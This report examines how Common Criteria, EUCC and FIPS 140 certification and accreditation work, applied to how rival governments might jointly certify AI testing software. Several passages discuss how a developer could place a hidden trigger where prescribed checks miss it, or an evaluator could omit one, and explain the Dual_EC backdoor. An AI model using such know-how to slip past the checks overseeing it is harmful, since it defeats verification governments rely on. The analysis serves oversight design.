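A collaborative protection profile (cPP) makes results easier to compare only if companies keep to it. Under exact conformance, which the US scheme requires, a company's security target must contain the profile's requirements and may add only what the profile allows. The laboratory then examines only what is in the security target.

Exact conformance took a long time to enter the standard. atsec's *as you like it* traces its history. It first appeared for less than a year, and by the time addenda were proposed in May 2017, several profiles already required it. The 2022 edition formally added it to the Common Criteria, along with "evaluation activities", the specific checks that a profile prescribes for each security function. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), laboratories may start new work under the previous edition only until 31 December 2026, and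 only if that work claims exact conformance.

The drawback is that a company can't raise the assurance level on its own initiative. A security target that claims exact conformance may not add to an EAL, so if a profile for testing frameworks didn't include a source code review, a company that wanted one could not make it part of the certified examination. Whoever writes the profile therefore has to anticipate every check that companies might want.

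### Why the members lowered the limit

The members' management committee agreed in outline to the change at a meeting on 17 September 2012. According to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), every nation supported cPPs and thought they would help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two nations, which the statement does not name, objected to limiting all other recognition to EAL 2.

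The emphasis on repeatable results suggests that members were unhappy with each other's results. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) read the statement as a list of things the committee had failed to achieve, and concluded that some nations no longer trusted others' certificates at the old levels. atsec (2013) blamed the lack of clear competence rules for laboratories and certification bodies, and the lack of proper procedures for overseeing them. It also counted 119 protection profiles on the official website and found that none had yet been developed in the new way.

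atsec sells security evaluations, so it stood to lose business if deeper examinations stopped earning recognition abroad. Its diagnosis still fits the committee's own words, and the two differ mainly about the cure. The committee wanted to reduce the room for judgement by writing better profiles, while atsec wanted firmer control over the people who exercise it.

The standard has always left room for judgement. A talk at the smart card research conference CARDIS (2012) quotes that year's edition, which calls for "objective and repeatable results" even though there is no absolute scale for expressing them. The current methodology also leaves much to each national scheme, including how it checks its evaluators' work and which methods of vulnerability analysis it accepts. For the deepest testing, at EAL 7, the methodology gives no general guidance and refers evaluators to their own scheme.

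### Higher limits among European partners

European governments recognised each other's certificates at higher assurance levels than the CCRA required. The Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS) was a European Commission body. Under its *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), eight countries recognised certificates up to EAL 4 generally, and higher in a few technical domains. France and Germany also belonged to the CCRA. After 2014, a French EAL 4 certificate without a cPP could therefore be recognised at EAL 4 in Germany but only at EAL 2 in Japan.

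The eight's arrangement was tighter in other ways too. Only countries in the European Union or the European Free Trade Association could join. Members committed to recognising certificates, whereas CCRA members "plan" to. They also refused to admit purely commercial certification bodies, arguing that the agreement depended on "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations".

For recognition above EAL 4, a certification body had to give extra proof of competence in the product's technical domain and apply shared documents on how to attack that kind of product. One domain is hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, whose makers enclose the sensitive parts to keep attackers out. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, replaces the general method of scoring attack potential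 with one for these devices. It has a separate factor for how many samples an attacker needs, and covers attacks that physically break into the device. The EU's own scheme has since replaced SOG-IS and builds on that group's procedures and documents.

### Judgement, cost and national security

One explanation for all these limits is that states recognise less as the examination depends more on expert judgement. The best evidence for this is the exception for cPPs. Other members give no weight to an EAL 4 source code review unless it is done under a cPP and laboratories in different countries can reproduce the work. The review is equally deep in both cases, but under a cPP the result depends less on who did it. The shared attack documents in the European technical domains serve a similar purpose.

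The need for judgement doesn't rise steadily with the assurance level. The planned search for vulnerabilities at EAL 5 is more orderly than the search at EAL 4, where evaluators follow their suspicions, and a mathematical proof at EAL 7 may be the easiest evidence for a foreign expert to check. If the need for judgement fully explained the ceiling, one might expect members to recognise such proofs while refusing the vaguer parts of EAL 4. A partial explanation is that someone still has to judge whether the mathematical model matches the real product.

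It also matters who makes the judgement. The SOG-IS countries recognised all of each other's EAL 4 certificates without requiring reproducible profiles, while the CCRA was becoming more cautious. The CCRA had grown from 13 countries in May 2000 to at least 25 by September 2014. A small group of neighbours can get to know each other's evaluators and notice when their work gets worse. This is harder with twice as many members, some of which have only recently set up a scheme.

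Cost is a weaker explanation for the 2014 change. atsec (2012) pointed out that wide recognition lets a company spread the cost of a security evaluation over a larger market. Deeper evaluations cost more, so everyone saves more by not repeating them, and a concern for cost should have led members to raise the limit. Members may have hoped that a low limit would steer companies away from long, expensive evaluations and towards cPPs, but that saved little for a company that already had an EAL 4 product to sell abroad. Cost does help to explain the limit chosen in 2000, since under the standard EAL 4 is about as high as an ordinary commercial product can be expected to go.

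National security explains less of the CCRA's lower ceiling than one might expect. Both versions of the CCRA let a member decline a certificate for classified uses at any assurance level. SOG-IS had an almost identically worded exception and still recognised higher assurance levels. Governments could already protect their secrets in 2000 without a lower ceiling for ordinary office firewalls. Security may be part of the reason the CCRA has never extended general recognition to EAL 5 and above, where products are more likely to guard something valuable and the best attack techniques may be secret.

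The evidence therefore favours the explanation from judgement, though states will accept quite a lot of judgement from experts they know well. Rival governments do not know each other's experts that well, so they would have to rely mostly on examinations that their own experts could reproduce. For AI testing software, they would need to write a joint profile that specifies how to examine the source code, because EAL 2 does not require evaluators to see it. But a company that planned to add a hidden trigger could also read the profile and put the trigger where none of the prescribed checks would find it.

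## How laboratories and certification bodies are accredited and checked

A joint profile would tell a laboratory what to check in AI testing software, but a foreign government would still have to believe that the laboratory had checked it. A statement that the evaluators read the source code and found no hidden trigger looks the same whether they spent six weeks on it or an afternoon. The CCRA's members deal with this mostly by checking organisations, in several layers:

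| Who or what comes under scrutiny | Who does the checking | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | National accreditation body | General competence and impartiality in testing |
| Laboratory | Certification body or government agency | Ability to do Common Criteria work |
| Each security evaluation | Certification body | Whether the evidence supports the verdicts |
| Certification body | National accreditation body, unless the CCRA's own rules apply | Competence and impartiality in certifying |
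| Certification body | Experts from other CCRA members | Whether it supervises its laboratories properly |
| Accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | Whether it accredits competently |

Foreign experts see documents about an actual product only when they assess a certification body, and even then they do not repeat the laboratory's tests.

### Accreditation and licensing

Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as Sweden's Swedac, decides whether a laboratory has competent staff, sound methods, proper records and protection against pressure on its judgement. Annex B of the CCRA also accepts a laboratory set up by national law if it meets equivalent requirements.

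The standard is general enough to also cover laboratories that measure lead in drinking water, so CCRA members want separate evidence that a laboratory can examine IT products. The certification body gathers this evidence when it licenses the laboratory.

In Sweden, for example, CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) requires an applicant for a licence to be accredited already and to document its management, its physical and information security, and its staff's qualifications. The most informative requirement is a pilot certification, from which the applicant submits the certificate, the certification report and the full, unpublished evaluation technical report. CSEC can therefore judge the applicant's actual work, and it lets the applicant comment before it decides.

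The corresponding standard for certification bodies is ISO/IEC 17065. It requires that the people who decide whether to certify a product took no part in evaluating it. A state-owned certification body can instead meet the CCRA's own rules in Annex C, which cover mostly the same topics.

### Shadow certification, step by step

Home-country accreditation doesn't entitle a certification body to recognition abroad. Experts from existing members must first watch it at work, under Annex G of the CCRA and a detailed procedure, CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020). It goes as follows:

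1. The applicant writes to the chair of the Management Committee. It promises to pay all the visiting team's costs, even if the application fails, and offers at least two security evaluations as candidates. These need not be finished, but the laboratory must already have analysed most of the evidence.
2. A subcommittee puts together a team of at least two experts, which the Management Committee approves. Annex G requires them to come from at least two member states. Each needs two years' experience as a certifier, and other members may ask to send observers.
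3. The visitors' side chooses one of the candidates. About four weeks before the visit, the team starts reading the applicant's procedures. It looks at how the body trains its staff, deals with conflicts of interest and keeps its laboratories consistent with one another.
4. The team spends up to two weeks at the certification body. It interviews the certifiers, checks whether they follow their written procedures, and goes through how they resolved contentious points in the chosen case.
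5. The team writes a report listing any faults. The applicant has six months to correct them.
6. Once the subcommittee agrees that the applicant has dealt with every fault, the Management Committee votes.

An applicant may submit two more evaluations completed in the previous year. If the team has time to review them and finds them compliant, those products can receive recognised certificates too.

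The applicant picks the two cases that the team chooses between, and a body with uneven standards would presumably put forward its best work. The procedure partly makes up for this weakness by letting the team ask for more material from the other case when the chosen one doesn't show enough of the body's work.

The application includes a legal declaration, which would matter more between rival countries than it does between friendly ones. The applicant must describe every national law that directly affects its evaluations and certifications. It must also state that no present or imminent law would give it or its products an unfair advantage, or otherwise frustrate the arrangement. For instance, a law requiring laboratories to report newly found weaknesses to an intelligence agency would seem to belong in the declaration. However, the applicant writes the declaration itself, and a secret order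 to a laboratory would be unlikely to appear in it.

### What the visitors may read

The team may read everything that the certification body used to supervise the chosen evaluation. This includes:

- the laboratory's work plan, which the team can compare with the hours its staff actually spent
- the security target and the evaluation technical report
- the laboratory's reports of problems, and the certifier's comments on how it resolved them
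- minutes of meetings and the certification body's internal technical records.

The visitors see far more than a government does when it merely recognises a certificate. They can trace an awkward finding from the evaluator's first note to the certifier's final decision and check whether anyone failed to pursue it.

Confidentiality still limits what the visiting team can see. The applicant arranges non-disclosure agreements before the visit and may supply redacted versions of internal documents it can't share in full. The procedure doesn't give the team a right to enter, so a laboratory can refuse to admit it, in which case the certification body tries to hold the meeting at its own offices. Some team members may also lack permission to enter a secure area, though the procedure discourages splitting the team so that only some members see the evidence.

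A more important restriction than secrecy is that the visiting team "should not independently review the work of the evaluation facility", because accreditation is supposed to cover it. The team checks only whether the laboratory's reports were good enough for the certification body to judge the work.

This is a reasonable way to catch a careless certification body, because the visitors can find gaps in the laboratory's reasoning that the certifiers never asked about. But it works poorly when a laboratory lies well. If an evaluator noticed a trigger in AI testing software and left it out of the report, the certifier would have nothing to query, and the visitors would be reviewing how the certifier supervised a false but tidy file. Somebody would have to examine the software again to catch the omission.

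### Periodic assessment

After admission, a certification body undergoes what the CCRA calls voluntary periodic assessment. Under Annex D, these assessments should take place no more than five years apart and cover at least two products. The body again has six months to correct any faults.

The assessment is voluntary. It needs the consent of the state concerned, which may withdraw that consent partway through. This fits an arrangement that nobody can enforce in court, but it lets a state that expects a bad report stop the visit before the team finishes. The other members would surely notice and could dispute particular certificates, though they would have less evidence.

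The five-year interval between assessments is also long enough that a certification body could become careless a few months after one assessment and issue five-year certificates for more than four years before the next. This is perhaps tolerable for an office firewall, because buyers have other sources of information about a popular product. An inspector who relies on one piece of AI testing software to check a rival's compliance would have little other evidence.

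### Private certification bodies in the European Union

The European Union recently gave the CCRA's members a chance to rely on accreditation alone. The EU's scheme, the EUCC, began operating in early 2025 and allows several commercial certification bodies in each country. CSEC gives 27 February 2026 as the last day the national bodies could issue new certificates under their old schemes.

The dispute is very unlikely to be about the technical standard, because both arrangements use the Common Criteria. According to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024), governments in the CCRA share the standard's copyright with ISO, and their version was to be a basis for EUCC certificates during a transition period.

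European law requires certification bodies and laboratories to be accredited. For "high", the higher of the EUCC's two levels, they also need authorisation from a national cybersecurity authority. The level depends on how thoroughly evaluators look for weaknesses, measured on the regulation's AVA_VAN scale (EUR-Lex, 2025). Even if a European company is both accredited and authorised, its certificates do not automatically qualify for recognition under the CCRA.

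The members' solution is a March 2025 procedure called "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". Under this procedure, a government body that belongs to the CCRA must also license the certification body and the laboratory, and oversee every certificate that is to carry the CCRA mark.

In Sweden, CSEC now does this job. A private certification body normally sends it the draft security target and an assessment plan near the start, and CSEC says whether the work may go ahead under the CCRA. Later, CSEC reads the evaluation technical report, the certification report and the draft certificate, and checks that the certification body has closed every open point. If satisfied, CSEC approves the mark and publishes the certificate on the official Common Criteria portal.

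CSEC can do all of its checking at the end, or after the company has its EUCC certificate. In the latter case, the certification body reissues the certificate with the mark added. If CSEC finds a problem, it withholds the mark, but the EUCC certificate remains valid. A product could therefore qualify under the European scheme but not for recognition in Japan, based on the same evidence.

The new procedure keeps the CCRA's old rule that a government agency must authorise a private body's certificates, so it isn't strong evidence that members distrust private companies. Members could have changed the rule and treated accreditation under European law as enough, but they preferred to have an official of a member government look at each case. Apparently they trust a government that risks its own standing in the arrangement, and accreditation supports that trust but doesn't replace it.

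Competition also makes supervision harder. When a country had one certification body, a periodic assessment only had to examine that body. CSEC now expects an assessment to include at least one certificate from each commercial body it has licensed, and perhaps interviews and office visits. In October 2025 the CCRA was still working out how to adapt its assessments, and one possibility was to visit only a sample of the companies.

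### The first year of co-existence

Private bodies were issuing certificates before the old schemes closed. TrustCB, a Dutch company, is licensed for both EUCC levels, and the Dutch authorities allow its certificates to receive CCRA recognition if the developer requests it. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists a secure chip from NXP, certified at level "high" on 19 August 2025 after an evaluation by the commercial laboratory SGS Brightsight.

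On 8 June 2026, sec-certs' *Data*, from a project that collects security certificates for analysis, counted only 36 certificates on the EU cybersecurity agency's site. There are also signs that the route to wider recognition works. Of 20 consecutive entries in sec-certs' Common Criteria list, dated between 14 May and 1 June 2026, 13 have EUCC numbers. But 11 of those 13 are versions of the same French software for identity documents, so they reflect a busy month for one manufacturer more than a broad trend.

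One of the French entries still carries a number from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which suggests that a government body still certifies products in France under the new rules. That would be an exception to CSEC's prediction that private bodies would take over certification in the EU.

A more relevant example for rival states is a 2026 certification report, recorded by sec-certs, on optical network equipment from ZTE, a Chinese company. SGS Brightsight evaluated the equipment. China is outside the CCRA, but a Chinese developer can hire a European laboratory and obtain a European certificate. Europeans can accept this more easily than the findings of a laboratory in China, because the people judging the product are still in Europe.

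Officials have been fairly open about problems with the new system, at least in the titles and summaries of their talks. At the Common Criteria conference in Rome in September 2026, Italy's certification body planned to discuss difficulties in licensing EU-based laboratories, according to ICCC's *Scheme Update of the Italian Certification Body* (2026). The growing number of companies that work across borders probably makes these difficulties worse, since a laboratory in one country may work for a certification body in another. ICCC's *Lessons Learned from Implementing EUCC and Managing an Evolving Environment* (2026) described that growth and covered the question of where the scheme needed more clarity and alignment.

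ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* records amendments to the rules in December 2024, which changed the documents on accrediting laboratories and certification bodies, and again in December 2025. Capacity is also a concern. ENISA's *2026 European Cybersecurity Certification Conference* (2026) included a panel on accreditation bottlenecks up to 2028.

A few months of certificates can't show whether private bodies certify products less carefully, because a missed weakness may take years to come to light. Companies are using the system, though, and governments find the extra supervision hard work. At a panel in Rome, ICCC's *Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition* (2026), national scheme leaders were still asking whether they were getting any closer to "true mutual recognition".

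### The developer pays

All these checks operate in a system where the developer chooses and pays the laboratory. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria objected to this arrangement in their 2009 paper on the economics of security certification, *Certification and Evaluation*. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it has reason to choose the laboratory that will give it the least trouble. A laboratory with a reputation for being difficult may lose customers. The product's buyer would benefit from a strict examination but does not hire the laboratory.

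The EUCC strengthens the objection, because the certification body, like the laboratory, may now be a company looking for customers. The two may even belong to the same group. atsec offers both evaluation and certification, and advertises this as a "seamless end-to-end" process. Its *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes the first certificate from its certification body, for which an atsec laboratory in Sweden evaluated a program for erasing files. The program needed only the lower EUCC level, "substantial".

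This does not mean that anyone behaved improperly. The company could reply that ISO/IEC 17065 requires someone other than the evaluators to make the certification decision, and that accreditors check compliance. A government body also reads the file if the product is to carry the CCRA mark. Still, the group loses money twice when an employee of the certification body rejects a colleague's evaluation, and separating the two teams doesn't remove the group's financial interest in approval.

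A better argument for the system is that a laboratory's licence brings it long-term business worth much more than the fee for evaluating one firewall. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* counts more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes since 2002, and a laboratory with that much work at stake would be foolish to risk its licence over one lenient report. The company adds that 52 of those products reached the US list of compliant products. This is some outside evidence of quality, since NIAP makes its own listing decisions, but it is little evidence about the other products, whose makers may never have applied.

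The threat of losing a licence works better when a laboratory is more likely to be caught. It should deter a laboratory from passing a product that plainly fails a prescribed test, because a certifier may ask for the test record. It does less to make evaluators search hard. An evaluator who stops looking after two days and one who finds nothing after ten may write similar reports, and the developer is happy with either. Prescribed tests leave less room for leniency, but finding a hidden trigger depends on effort that nobody specified in advance.

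There is also a practical argument for letting developers pay. If governments paid, they would have to choose which of thousands of products to examine, and a company with no government customers might never get an examination. This argument is weaker for AI testing software, because two rival governments would need certificates for only a handful of programs and could afford to choose the laboratories together and pay them from a common fund. That would remove the developer's leverage over the laboratory, but not the leverage of the government in whose territory the laboratory sits, which is the more serious worry between rivals.

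The Dutch authorities seem aware of the commercial side of the problem. Their talk at the ICCC in Rome, *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification*, described risk-based supervision meant to support both certification quality and "fair competition" among the companies. To keep competition fair, a regulator has to stop laboratories from winning customers by being lenient.

### Accreditation across borders

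Accreditation bodies also check one another, under a system with a much wider membership than the CCRA's. For years, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this system for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it mainly for certification bodies. Experts from one country's accreditation body assessed another country's, and bodies that passed could sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

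A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has taken over this work. According to DAkkS, the German accreditation body, it launched on 1 January 2026 and began operating after a general assembly in April. It aims to cover all areas of accreditation, from testing laboratories to biobanks.

National accreditation bodies describe the effect of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated's agreement differently. *Launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), from the Italian body Accredia, presents the agreement as an unequivocal guarantee that results and certificates from accredited organisations will be recognised. DAkkS is more cautious, saying that recognition follows only if states refer to the agreement in law or voluntary schemes refer to it in their contracts.

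Experience under the Common Criteria supports DAkkS's position. EU members of the CCRA already accept one another's accreditation bodies, but they still need a government licence and a check on each certificate before it can carry the CCRA mark.

The Chinese and Russian accreditation bodies, CNAS and RusAccreditation, had signed ILAC's agreement for laboratories before the merger that created Global ACI. Those signatures may not carry over unchanged to Global ACI, particularly Russia's after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each signature also covers only certain kinds of accreditation, so anyone planning to rely on one would need to check Global ACI's current list of signatories and their scopes.

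For an agreement on AI testing software, the network's main benefit is a common starting point for rivals. Chinese and American laboratories can both work to ISO/IEC 17025, and assessors on each side know what records to ask for, so the two governments could build on that without first negotiating what a competent laboratory is. An accreditor checks whether a laboratory can test properly and has arrangements to keep it impartial, but has no good way to establish what the laboratory would do if its own government ordered it to overlook something.

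## FIPS 140: one validation programme run by two states

A government that doubts a foreign certification body could ask to review the evidence jointly with it. The United States and Canada have done this since July 1995 for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data, sign messages and generate keys. Their Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run by NIST and the Canadian Cyber Centre, checks modules against a US government standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. Before the programme, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office assessed encryption products for itself, and vendors had to support each assessment.

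US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive unclassified information with cryptography. Canada strongly recommends validated modules but does not require them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, equivalent to plaintext.

### The module and its boundary

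The vendor draws a boundary around the hardware or software that does the cryptography, and the validation covers only what is inside it. A module can be a chip, a software library or a complete device. NIST's *IUT List*, which names modules still at the laboratories, included one for a cockpit voice recorder in November 2026.

In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Masaryk University researcher Mariia Bakhtina says that a FIPS 140 certificate provides no assurance about the application or system around the cryptographic module. If a messaging app uses a validated library, for example, the validation covers the library's encryption but not the app, which might store an unencrypted copy of every message.

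FIPS 140 gives the vendor much less freedom than the Common Criteria often does, because the standard itself sets the requirements in 11 areas, such as physical security, self-tests and the handling of keys. The vendor mainly chooses which of four levels to aim for:

| Level | Typical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and ordinary commercial components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering; operators log in by role |
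| 3 | The module erases its secrets if someone opens it; operators log in as individuals |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Unlike a higher Common Criteria assurance level, a higher FIPS level means that the module itself must have stronger protection.

A module's overall rating is its lowest score in any area that applies to it, so the module can be stronger in some areas than the rating suggests. For example, Apple has labelled one module in the queue "SL2/PHY3", meaning level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises buyers that the overall rating isn't necessarily the most important one.

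### From the laboratory to the list

The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which must not have designed or built any part of the module. The laboratory first has the module's algorithms tested under a related scheme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). If the module contains its own source of randomness, that source needs separate validation.

The laboratory then tests the module as a whole. The test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, turns each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module, then lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. For example, if the module must stop working after a failed self-test, a tester might make the test fail and then try to encrypt something. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, laboratories also review the module's source code, which Common Criteria requires only from EAL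 4 up.

When every requirement is met, the laboratory sends its report to the CMVP, where it waits for reviewers. They return written comments, and the laboratory answers them, often after asking the vendor for more information. If the laboratory takes longer than 90 days to answer, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it normally drops the module from the queue. Once the reviewers have no more comments, the CMVP adds the module to its public list of validated modules. At the end of each month, both governments sign a single certificate that covers all of that month's validations.

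The process does catch mistakes. NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011) reported that 61 percent of the modules brought in for testing had security flaws that were corrected during the process. The figure came from the laboratories, which had an interest in showing that their work was useful. Even if many of the flaws were minor, 61 percent is a large share for products their makers thought were ready.

Anyone who later believes that a validated module fails a requirement can write to the CMVP. The CMVP first forwards the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module, so the laboratory is the first to judge whether it made a mistake. NIST and the Cyber Centre then review the laboratory's answer and decide together whether to revoke the validation, attach a warning or leave it unchanged.

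### Two governments, one decision

Canada and the United States normally issue FIPS 140 certificates jointly, so neither has to recognise a certificate issued by the other. Officials from both countries can read the laboratory's full report, including the vendor's commercial secrets, whereas a Japanese ministry recognises a Swedish certificate under the CCRA without seeing the evidence behind it. The FIPS 140 programme manual has no rule for resolving disagreements between Canada and the United States, so presumably either country can block a validation by withholding its agreement.

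A jointly run programme seems attractive for rival states, since each could check AI testing software for itself before agreeing to its use. But each would have to show its evidence to the other, and a quarrel could stop the programme. NIST and the Cyber Centre can settle disagreements quietly because their governments are close allies.

The United States has more authority over the programme than Canada does. The US Secretary of Commerce approves the standard, and NIST accredits the laboratories and sets the list of acceptable algorithms. A rival of the United States would be unlikely to accept Canada's position.

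Even the United States and Canada don't share every report. When a report falls under US arms export controls, the laboratory sends it only to NIST, and American reviewers handle it alone. The space for Canada's signature reads "Not Applicable – ITAR", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the public entry omits the names of the module and its vendor. NIST describes such cases as rare, but they would be much more likely under an agreement on AI, as would use of the CCRA's exception for classified information.

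### A known-answer test

Algorithm testing requires less trust than any other part of the process. SHA-256, for example, is a common algorithm for calculating hashes, and its published definition allows only one output for each input. For the three letters "abc", the output is:

`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

A tester gives the module "abc" and compares its output with this string. If even one character differs, the module has not computed SHA-256 of "abc". The cause could be a programming mistake, a faulty chip or a line break the tester accidentally sent after the letters, and the mismatch does not show which. An official in Beijing can calculate the correct answer as easily as one in Ottawa, so nobody has to take the laboratory's word for it.

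A match proves less, since a program could pass by storing this one answer. The CAVP therefore uses many inputs that the developer cannot predict. One of its tests feeds outputs back in as inputs 100,000 times. A module that passes has very probably implemented the algorithm correctly for ordinary inputs.

A module could still contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only when its input begins with a particular 128-bit pattern. The probability that a million random inputs (about 2^20) would include that pattern is roughly 2^20 / 2^128 = 2^-108, or about 3 in 10^33. Random testing would never find the trigger in practice, though someone reading the source code might.

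Modules also run known-answer tests on themselves while in use, and must stop operating if the answer is wrong. This catches a chip that has broken since it left the factory, but a module built to give false results could report that it had passed.

The laboratory must also make sure that the test results apply to the product it is evaluating. Patel describes algorithm certificates that vendors earned on a different processor, or before they patched the software. Others cover the right library but not the mode or key size that the product uses.

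Parts of AI testing software could have tests like these. A simple rule-based grader should always give the same mark to the same answer, and either government could check that on its own computers. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks has no published correct value, so the two governments would first need to agree on reference models with known abilities.

### Dual_EC, when the standard was suspect

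Known-answer tests do not check whether the algorithm itself is sound. According to atsec's *Commercial Assurance of Cryptography in North America*, CAVP certificates by themselves give no assurance of this either. The best-known example of this problem is Dual_EC, a random number generator that came from the NSA and that NIST approved in 2006 in Special Publication 800-90. Modules make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

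Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but it cannot feasibly recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q, then keeps the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next secret.

An outsider who sees the output normally learns nothing about the next secret. But suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can multiply the output point by *d*:

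*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

An attacker can use the result to compute the next secret, and then every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output on the most commonly used curve, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output.

Whoever chose the two points could easily have known *d*. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed this out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, presented at a cryptography conference in 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

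The 2006 standard did not show how the points were chosen. One appendix explained how developers could generate their own, but another required the supplied points in any application that needed FIPS 140 certification. Replacing the suspect points therefore meant giving up validation. A correct implementation that used them would pass every known-answer test, because the expected answers were calculated from the same two points.

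In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from its draft in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015. NIST never confirmed a back door, and the published documents did not include *d*. The evidence for a deliberate weakness is therefore strong but circumstantial.

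Canada's involvement did not prevent this. According to the *New York Times*, the Canadian signals intelligence agency was running the work on a corresponding ISO standard when the NSA persuaded it to let the Americans rewrite the draft. That agency also ran the validation programme with NIST. Although both governments were checking modules against the standard, Canada, the junior partner, apparently deferred to the United States on its contents.

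A rival state would probably have asked where P and Q came from. Joint review by states that distrust each other might be better than review by allies at raising such questions, provided each side had enough experts of its own. An outside panel told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

The tests also missed a simpler problem. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, disclosed that a bug made the Dual_EC generator in their validated module unusable. The generator had passed the algorithm tests, and apparently nobody had tried to use it since.

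### The queue in late 2026

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining validations under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to the "historical" list. By 30 November, every named module in the queue was awaiting validation under FIPS 140-3, which took effect in 2019.

Historical status is milder than revocation. Agencies may keep using a historical module if they judge the risk acceptable, and NIST supports buying one for an existing system. Nobody may cite a revoked validation as evidence of compliance.

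The change has still caused trouble for buyers. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which oversees the testing of voting machines, called it a challenge for that work in *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026). FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, told companies whose new module was still in the queue that they could either switch to it before its validation or stay with the historical one, and that they should record either choice as a risk.

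The CMVP has been short of reviewers for years. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, it had completed only 19 validations under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024, and it decided to offer provisional validations to modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing company, judged that the provisional validations had not shortened waiting times much. He counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 people. He also showed a forecast that the queue would be gone by mid-2026.

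That was too optimistic, since FedRAMP counted 285 modules in active review in July 2026. By 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181, of which it named 172. They were at these stages:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review to start, or for payment of the fee | 16 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 52 |
| CMVP considering the answers | 19 |
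| Laboratory preparing a new submission | 13 |
| Final checks | 3 |

The wait before review used to be the longest part of validation. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel network module submitted in June 2025 waited 250 days for its review to start, then needed about three months to reach the final stage. sec-certs also records 301 days in the first waiting stage for an Amazon module. Newer submissions move faster but still take months. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that his company's module had entered the queue on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the CMVP was considering the laboratory's answers to its comments.

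Algorithm testing is already automated. A server sends out inputs and checks the answers. People still review the report on the whole module, but NIST is working on automating that review too. *New Publication*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, presented a draft guide to submitting test evidence in a structured form that software can process. The project had a demonstration server by May 2025. According to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, NIST was due to present a plan for adopting the system in April 2026.

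Automation should help with routine checks, but reviewers also rely on unwritten habits. In April 2026 NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* added items that reviewers had "always required" to the guidance on randomness. The same update deleted a passage that reviewers had not been applying. Practice had drifted from the written rules even in a programme with one review team and very detailed rules.

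Waits this long would be a serious problem for AI testing software. Developers release new models every few months, so a task set that was hard enough for one generation may be too easy for the next by the time two governments approve it.

### One international standard, several national programmes

FIPS 140-2 contained its own requirements, but FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The Federal Register (2019) explained the change by noting that companies now build and sell commercial cryptography globally. The same notice kept the CMVP in charge of validation and allowed NIST to change the requirements where the ISO standard permits it.

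The permitted changes are large. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* shows that a national validation authority may replace the standard's annexes on approved algorithms, key generation, authentication and some kinds of physical attack. NIST has replaced all four. Another country can therefore use the same main text and approve completely different algorithms:

| State | Who oversees validation | Requirements | Examples of approved algorithms |
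|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | NIST and the Cyber Centre | ISO/IEC 19790 with NIST's changes | AES, SHA-256 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Japanese version of ISO/IEC 19790 | AES, Camellia |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service | Korean version of ISO/IEC 19790 | ARIA, SEED, LEA |
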